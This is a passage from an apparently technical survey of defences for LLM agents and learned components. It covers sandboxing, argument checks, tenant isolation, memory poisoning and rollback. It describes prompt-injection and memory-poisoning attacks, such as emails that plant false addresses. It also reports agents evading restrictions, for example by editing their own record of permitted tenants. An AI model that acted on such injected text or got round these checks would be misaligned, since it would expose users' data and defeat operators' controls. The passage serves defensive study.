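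One failure clearly happened because the abstract planner had not seen the installed apps. A user asked the system to find a future flight, and the planner invented an app that searches for flights. The installed app looked up existing reservations instead, so the matching model rejected it, even though the user probably wanted a reservation lookup. A planner that had seen the installed app could have guessed what the user meant. Li and colleagues suggest that users could add more detail to their requests.

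ACE is better suited to tasks whose steps can be planned in advance, such as loading a document and summarising it. It is less suited to a request like "do whatever my manager's latest email asks", because the steps are in the email, which the planner must not read. ACE also handles only one request at a time so far, with no follow-up questions.

### Four agents from 2026

Separate contexts are still uncommon in the open-source agents that people run on their own computers. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025, and three similar agents: IronClaw, a version designed for security; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. These agents can use local files, run commands and log in to the user's accounts. They can also install skills, which are instructions from other developers that sometimes include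 programs.

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent with an operating system. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, tools to system calls, the main process to the kernel, and the context to memory. However, none of the four agents deliberately divided the context. Results from one tool stayed there while the model called the next, and disappeared only incidentally, for example when the agent shortened a long conversation.

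The researchers tried 16 attacks, using mostly the recommended default settings. Some attacks made no sense for some agents, which lacked the relevant feature. This table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded:

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tool calls | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
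| The sandbox around the agent | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security checks | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The three agents with an active sandbox blocked nearly all the attacks on it. The fourth, OpenClaw, does not use one by default. NemoClaw's container protected the host computer well but did little to separate the users and skills inside it from one another. All four agents let one user obtain data from another user's conversations, and all four would send messages to people who had not contacted them.

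An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so these counts show which attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed. Most of the tests used a single language model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with two other models, most still worked, though some needed different wording.

They suggest giving each tool call a new context with only the data it needs, and labelling each piece of text with its source. They have not built this. Something would also have to decide what data each call needs, and if a language model decided this after reading untrusted text, an attacker might be able to influence the decision.

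### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Giving an agent fewer tools limits the harm it can do, but a single tool can have both harmless and harmful uses. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three products for building agents. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to a payment service.

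All three frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed. If an agent has a refund tool and the model supplies an amount and an account number of the right type, the framework passes them on. If an attacker's text determined the account number, the refund tool becomes a confused deputy. Developers can add their own checks or ask a person to approve each call, but they have to know that the framework doesn't do this by default.

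Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a piece of ordinary code between the model and the tools. It checks each call in turn:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, must have approved values.
3. Any amount of money must be a valid number within a limit.
4. A call that needs protection against accidental repetition must have a key that identifies it.
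5. ScopeGate refuses anything that has not passed every check, including calls that cause an error.

The approved values must come from the operator, not from a model's output. Otherwise, text that causes the model to use an attacker's account could also cause it to approve that account.

In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's money to a new account. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the list of allowed accounts. It also refused all 48 altered calls in a fixed test suite and all 29 unauthorized calls from a language model that tried to get past it. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number" as an amount, the same mistake that can let an invalid score through in the photo program.

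A single author ran these tests on his own software, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would do against independent attackers. The checks are also only as precise as the operator's lists. For example, ScopeGate would allow a refund below the limit to an approved customer who is not owed one.

In the tests, ScopeGate ran inside the application. That is enough against a misbehaving model, which can only output text. But an attacker who can run code in the same process could skip the check and call the payment service directly. To guard against this, both the check and the password for the payment service should be kept in a separate process. Mellafe Zuvic mentions this option but did not test it.

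### Leaving the customer out of the tool call

Operators can also remove a dangerous argument instead of checking it. Many online services store data for several customers, called tenants, in one database. A program that requests data usually specifies the tenant, and the server checks whether the program's login covers that tenant.

Suppose a manager's login covers 12 hotels, and the manager asks an agent about bookings at one of them. A malicious document makes the model request guest data from another of the 12. The server confirms that the login covers that hotel and returns the data. The check worked correctly, but the document has exposed all 12 hotels, not just the one the manager asked about.

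*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the tenant from the tool's arguments. A booking tool, for example, would accept a date and a status but not a hotel. The server would read the hotel from a signed credential that the model cannot change, and code below the tool would restrict every database query to that hotel. The model could still be led to seek another hotel's data, but it could not specify that hotel in a tool call.

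In an experiment with eight model configurations, the researchers gave models a plausible reason to request another tenant's data. When the tool calls had the usual tenant argument, the models requested it in 26 of 41 trials, and the server answered all 26. After the researchers removed the argument, no tool call could make that request, but in 12 of 56 trials the agent got around the restriction by changing the record of which tenants it could use. The method therefore works only if the agent has no write access to that record and no other route to the database.

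The benefit of the change depends on which tenants the credential covers. Baig and colleagues' formal goal is to keep an agent within the set of tenants that its login allows, and a correct check of the tenant argument also achieves this. Some of their tools have to work with several tenants, and in calls to those tools the model can still select any permitted tenant. In the hotel example, the server would need to issue a credential for just the one hotel to keep the agent out of the other 11.

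Moving the restriction into the database can also slow queries. In one arrangement, checking each row against a set of permitted tenants made queries 57 times slower, because the database could no longer use its index. Rewriting the query solved this where the tenant column had an index. An early version of the software also accepted digits from other scripts when reading the credential, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same tenant.

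### Files, network and credentials for a coding agent

A coding agent writes and runs its own commands, for example to build and test a program. Its developers can't list every safe command in advance, so they need to restrict what any command can access. Pirch and colleagues did not test coding agents such as Claude Code because they considered these agents' environments and privileges more tightly controlled.

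The sandbox rules for the photo classifier can be adapted to an agent that works on one project:

| | Available to commands in the sandbox | Kept outside |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The project folder and the necessary software, with the software read-only | The user's other files and the agent's own settings |
| Network | A connection to a filtering process | Direct access to the internet |
| Credentials | None | The access token for the online code repository |

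NemoClaw divides resources in much the same way, though it is a general assistant. Its agent can use only certain folders, some of them read-only, and cannot change its own configuration. A gateway filters its network connections, and the agent has no direct access to stored credentials. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, these restrictions blocked attempts to collect credentials, change the configuration and fetch arbitrary web pages.

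File restrictions have to cover every tool. If commands run in a sandbox but a separate file-editing tool runs in the agent's main process, the model can use that tool to change files that the commands can't reach. IronClaw has a gap of this kind because it sandboxes tools that it calls directly, but not those it reaches through a separate server. Files in the project folder can also cause harm later. If the agent adds a harmful command to a build script and the user runs the script in an ordinary terminal, the command runs with all the user's permissions.

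OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems during tests. A list of permitted sites reduces this risk, but an agent can still send private code to any permitted site that accepts uploads. The filtering process may therefore need to restrict kinds of request as well as destinations.

Keeping the repository token outside the sandbox stops the agent from copying it, but not from using it. If the filtering process adds the token to every request for the repository, a steered model can still replace good code with bad. The process could instead let the agent upload changes only to a branch, a separate copy of the code that a developer reviews before merging it into the main version.

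## Learned state that outlives the process

A harmful command that an agent adds to a build script stays in the project folder after the agent's process ends. Learned components also often save their own files and reload them when they restart. A restart clears damaged memory, which fixes many ordinary faults, and removes an attacker's code from the process, but it does not change files on disk.

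A component that adapts with use may read back several things when it starts:

- parameters that it has updated
- an agent's memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations and tasks
- a retrieval index, which the program uses to find stored text related to a question
- caches of earlier results, if the program saves them to disk

### From a postcard to a passport

Suppose the photo program's classifier learns from the user's corrections. When the user moves a picture to the right place, the classifier saves the picture's embedding together with the right label. If a later picture has a very similar embedding, the classifier returns the saved label instead of computing a new one. An attacker could exploit this without running any code:

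1. A stranger sends the user a holiday postcard, having altered its pixels so that its embedding resembles that of a passport page.
2. The classifier labels the postcard "document", so the program keeps it private.
3. The user sees an ordinary postcard and moves it to the shared album. The classifier saves its embedding with the label "beach".
4. The computer restarts. A new classifier process loads the original parameters and the saved corrections.
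5. A month later, the user photographs a passport. Its embedding is close to the postcard's, so the classifier returns "beach" and the main process uploads the picture.

Restarting the classifier every hour would not have helped, because each new process would have loaded the same correction.

### Who may write each kind of state

The photo program can protect its original parameters more easily than its corrections, because nothing the user does should change them. Stored state falls into three kinds:

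| State | Whose data can change it | Process that should have write permission | How to roll it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters of verified origin | The developer's, through signed releases | The updater | Reinstall an earlier signed version |
| Parameters updated from use | Anyone's whose data the component learns from | An update process that tests new parameters first | Return to an earlier saved version |
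| Text or records that the model reads | The user's, and often that of anyone who can send a message | A memory process that records where each entry came from | Remove the entry or restore a snapshot, then rebuild the index |

For fixed parameters, the developer signs each release with a private key, and the updater checks the signature before installing the release. The updater should also refuse old versions unless an administrator asks for one, because an attacker could offer an old version that is correctly signed but has a known flaw. The classifier needs only a read-only handle to the parameters.

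A developer cannot sign parameters in advance if they change every day on the user's computer. The process that trains them could write each new version to a temporary file, and a separate update process could test it on pictures with known labels before replacing the old version. Such a test can miss a targeted change, as the attack on the skin-cancer system showed. Removing one bad picture's influence later is also difficult, since a single training step can change millions of parameters, so the program has to return to an earlier version and train again without that picture. Chromium advises developers to treat parameters trained on a user's device as sensitive data because they may contain information about the user, and copies kept for rollback need the same protection.

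In the photo program, the main process should save the corrections, because it has the record of which pictures the user has moved. The classifier could then read corrections but not add them. This would stop a compromised classifier from saving thousands of false corrections, but it would not prevent the postcard attack, because the user really did move the picture.

### False memories in email assistants

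Language-model agents save text from many more sources. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text can enter an agent's long-term memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, save whatever seems relevant under a general rule, summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Once the agent decides to save something, it usually writes it to memory with no check in between. In tests on OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.

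In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied an attack they call GhostWriter, which targets office assistants. The attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it retrieves the false address and sends the message to the attacker. The attacker never touches the memory store, which the researchers assumed was fully protected against direct tampering.

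The researchers adapted five existing memory agents to handle email and calendars, and ran each with four language models. Every agent began with memories from a simulated working week. They then tried 16 attacks, five times each. The agents saved about 98% of the malicious messages, and the saved text changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past tasks instead of facts, was the least vulnerable.

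Tools for detecting prompt injection were little help. One detected none of the messages. Another, which used a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of the messages worded as instructions but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests, which can also be harmful if, for example, they contain a false address.

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, checks text both before the agent saves it and when the agent retrieves it. In the strictest version, a language model scores each new entry from 0 to 1 on seven points. Ordinary code rejects the entry if its score for harmlessness is below 0.6. Otherwise the code calculates

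F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

where C is the average score for sensitivity and source trust, and N is the average of the other four scores. It rejects entries with F below 0.4. A second language model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first one.

The formula alone is not very strict. Suppose an email from an unknown sender scores 0 for source trust and 1 for sensitivity, so C is 0.5. It also contradicts an existing memory and nobody can verify it, but it scores 1 on the two remaining points, so N is 0.5 too. F is then 0.5, and the entry passes. The defence therefore depends heavily on the first model's judgement of whether the text could do harm.

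That judgement was usually good in the tests. With both checks, average attack success fell below 12% for three of the models and to 20% for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of usefulness. However, Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence and could adapt their wording to it. *MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests for such attacks, reports that checks made when an agent saves text work much less well against anything subtler than a direct false entry.

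### When correct memories help

Existing memories can also protect an agent. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital patients and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another.

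The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the agent's memory was empty. After the researchers added six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded 6.67% of the time. The agent retrieved at most three entries per question, so the legitimate ones often displaced the false ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 52.94% to zero.

GhostWriter worked much better even though its targets already had a week of memories. One likely reason is that its attacker worded each message to resemble the user's later request. The hospital test also used only one pair of patients. Legitimate memories are probably most useful when they answer the same question as the false one, and an agent may have none about a colleague's supposedly new address.

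### Learning and acting in separate loops

Some programs have to learn while they run because conditions change too quickly for developers to train a model in advance. Microsoft's cloud servers use small programs to manage resources such as processor speed and memory. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for versions of these programs that learn on the server itself, and the framework separates learning from action.

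One of their three test programs, SmartOverclock, chooses a processor speed every second. A higher speed helps a customer's program that is busy calculating but wastes power if the program is waiting for a disk. SmartOverclock has two loops. The model loop learns and makes predictions:

1. It reads the processor's counters and discards impossible values.
2. It updates the model and predicts the best speed, giving each prediction an expiry time.
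3. It regularly checks whether faster speeds have brought the expected benefit. If not, SOL replaces the model's predictions with the normal speed while the model continues to learn.

The actuator loop sets the processor's speed and returns it to normal if it receives no valid prediction for five seconds. It separately measures the share of processor time spent on useful work, and stops overclocking if that share is too low, whatever the model predicts. Operators can call a cleanup function at any time, even if the program has crashed, that stops the program and restores the normal speed.

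Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced faults to test these safeguards:

| Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of counter readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| A broken model always chooses the highest speed for a program that is waiting for a disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| The model loop stalls for 30 seconds just as a program becomes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |

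The tests covered faults but not attacks. Both loops run as threads in one process, so an attacker who could run code in the model loop could also change the actuator's memory. Putting the loops in separate processes would prevent this, and the actuator would need only a speed and an expiry time from the model loop.

The safeguards work well because the processor's counters show, independently of the model, whether a faster speed is useful, but they have no mathematical guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) cautions that monitoring costs or having a fallback does not by itself give a system a proven limit on its worst performance.

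### Training behind a privacy filter

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) describe CITADEL++, a system for training one model on data from several organisations, in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*. It keeps the process that learns from private data separate from the process that changes the parameters. They designed it for cases such as a company training a secret model on hospital records. The hospitals can't inspect the company's training code, so Chen and colleagues assume that the code may try to steal data.

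Training takes place in virtual machines whose memory the cloud provider cannot read. In each round, trusted code in each hospital's virtual machine gives a sandboxed process the current model and a few records. That process runs the company's code to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change the model's parameters. It can communicate only with the trusted code that started it. Each round uses a new process with a clean file system, so the company's code can't save information about one patient and send it out later.

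The trusted code then applies the privacy filter. It scales down any record's gradient that exceeds a limit, then adds a random number, called a mask, to each value. The masks from all the hospitals add up to a small amount of random noise. Suppose three hospitals have gradients of 2, 3 and 1 for one parameter, and their masks are 40, −75 and 35.5. They send 42, −72 and 36.5. Each number looks random, but the total is 6.5, close to the true total of 6.

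The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much the result can reveal about any one record. If *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ in one record, and *M* is the training method, then for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy but usually a less accurate model. Each round uses up part of a fixed privacy allowance, and CITADEL++ stops training when none is left.

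The filter does not check whether a gradient improves the model, so it passes on gradients from a hospital's mislabeled scans like any others. It limits the effect of each record, but many bad records can still add up. The masks also make harmful gradients harder to detect, because each masked gradient looks random on its own. Chen and colleagues leave poisoning to separate checks on the datasets before training. Encryption keys tied to the agreed datasets prevent anyone from replacing the data later, but they do not show that the data is correct.

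*SABLE* (2023) addresses poisoning by combining gradients in a way that tolerates arbitrary values from fewer than half of the participants. A system that needs both privacy and protection against poisoning has to include both kinds of check.

Starting a new sandbox for every round adds little to the training time of larger models. With batches of 64 records, sandboxing accounted for 3.6% of training time for a language model, but 44.3% for a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

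### A poisoned record noticed on day 10

Suppose the photo program saves a snapshot of its corrections every midnight and keeps the latest seven. The user moves the postcard on day 1 and notices the problem on day 10. The available snapshots, from the ends of days 3 to 9, all contain the bad correction. The last clean snapshot was from the end of day 0, and the program deleted it at the end of day 7.

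Keeping snapshots for longer need not take much more space. Seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly snapshots cover about a year with 23 copies. But restoring an old snapshot also removes the good data added since. If the user makes five corrections a day, going back ten days would discard 50 corrections to remove one bad one.

The program can avoid this loss by logging each correction with its date and source. It can then start from the day 0 snapshot and add back every correction except the postcard. The classifier should not have permission to change the log or the snapshots, because an attacker who took over its process could otherwise delete the clean copies.

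*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines a log and snapshots for language-model agents. The system saves the agent's whole memory after every change and can restore any earlier version. This makes recovery fast, but without compression, a 10 MB memory that changes 100 times a day would produce 1 GB of snapshots daily. Restoring the memory also cannot undo actions outside it, such as an email the agent has already sent.

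Removing an entry is harder if the agent has used it to write others, for example by copying the colleague's false address into a summary and a saved procedure. The program then needs a record of which entries came from which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists this kind of recovery as an open problem. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state include any way to roll back, and none reports how well recovery works after corruption.

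Marking an entry as invalid may not be enough. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an outdated rule and its replacement. One outdated rule, for example, let a single employee transfer up to $1,000,000. Two systems returned both rules and ranked the outdated one first. The agents saw only the text of the rules, not the mark, and took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The researchers propose a separate guard that checks entries as the agent retrieves them. It can withhold an outdated rule only if the memory system reveals the mark or the two rules clearly conflict.

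### Security and the ability to adapt

The photo program could avoid most of these problems by keeping its parameters read-only and accepting only signed updates. Restarting a compromised classifier would then return it to a known state. But a signature shows only who released the parameters, so a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still produce a correctly signed release. The program would also repeat the same mistakes until the next update. If it kept mistaking a family's recipe cards for documents, the user would have to share each one by hand.

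Fixed parameters would defeat the purpose of SmartOverclock, because the best speed depends on what a customer's program is doing at that moment. A bad decision mostly wastes power, and the actuator can reverse it within seconds. Once the photo program has shown a passport to relatives, the disclosure can't be undone, so there is much less reason to let new data change that program's behaviour automatically.

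The program could still learn in one direction if its parameters stayed read-only and saved corrections could make it keep a picture private but never share one. The postcard would then have had no effect on the passport. The family would still have to share its recipe cards by hand, but the program could learn to recognise an unusual identity card after the user corrected it once.
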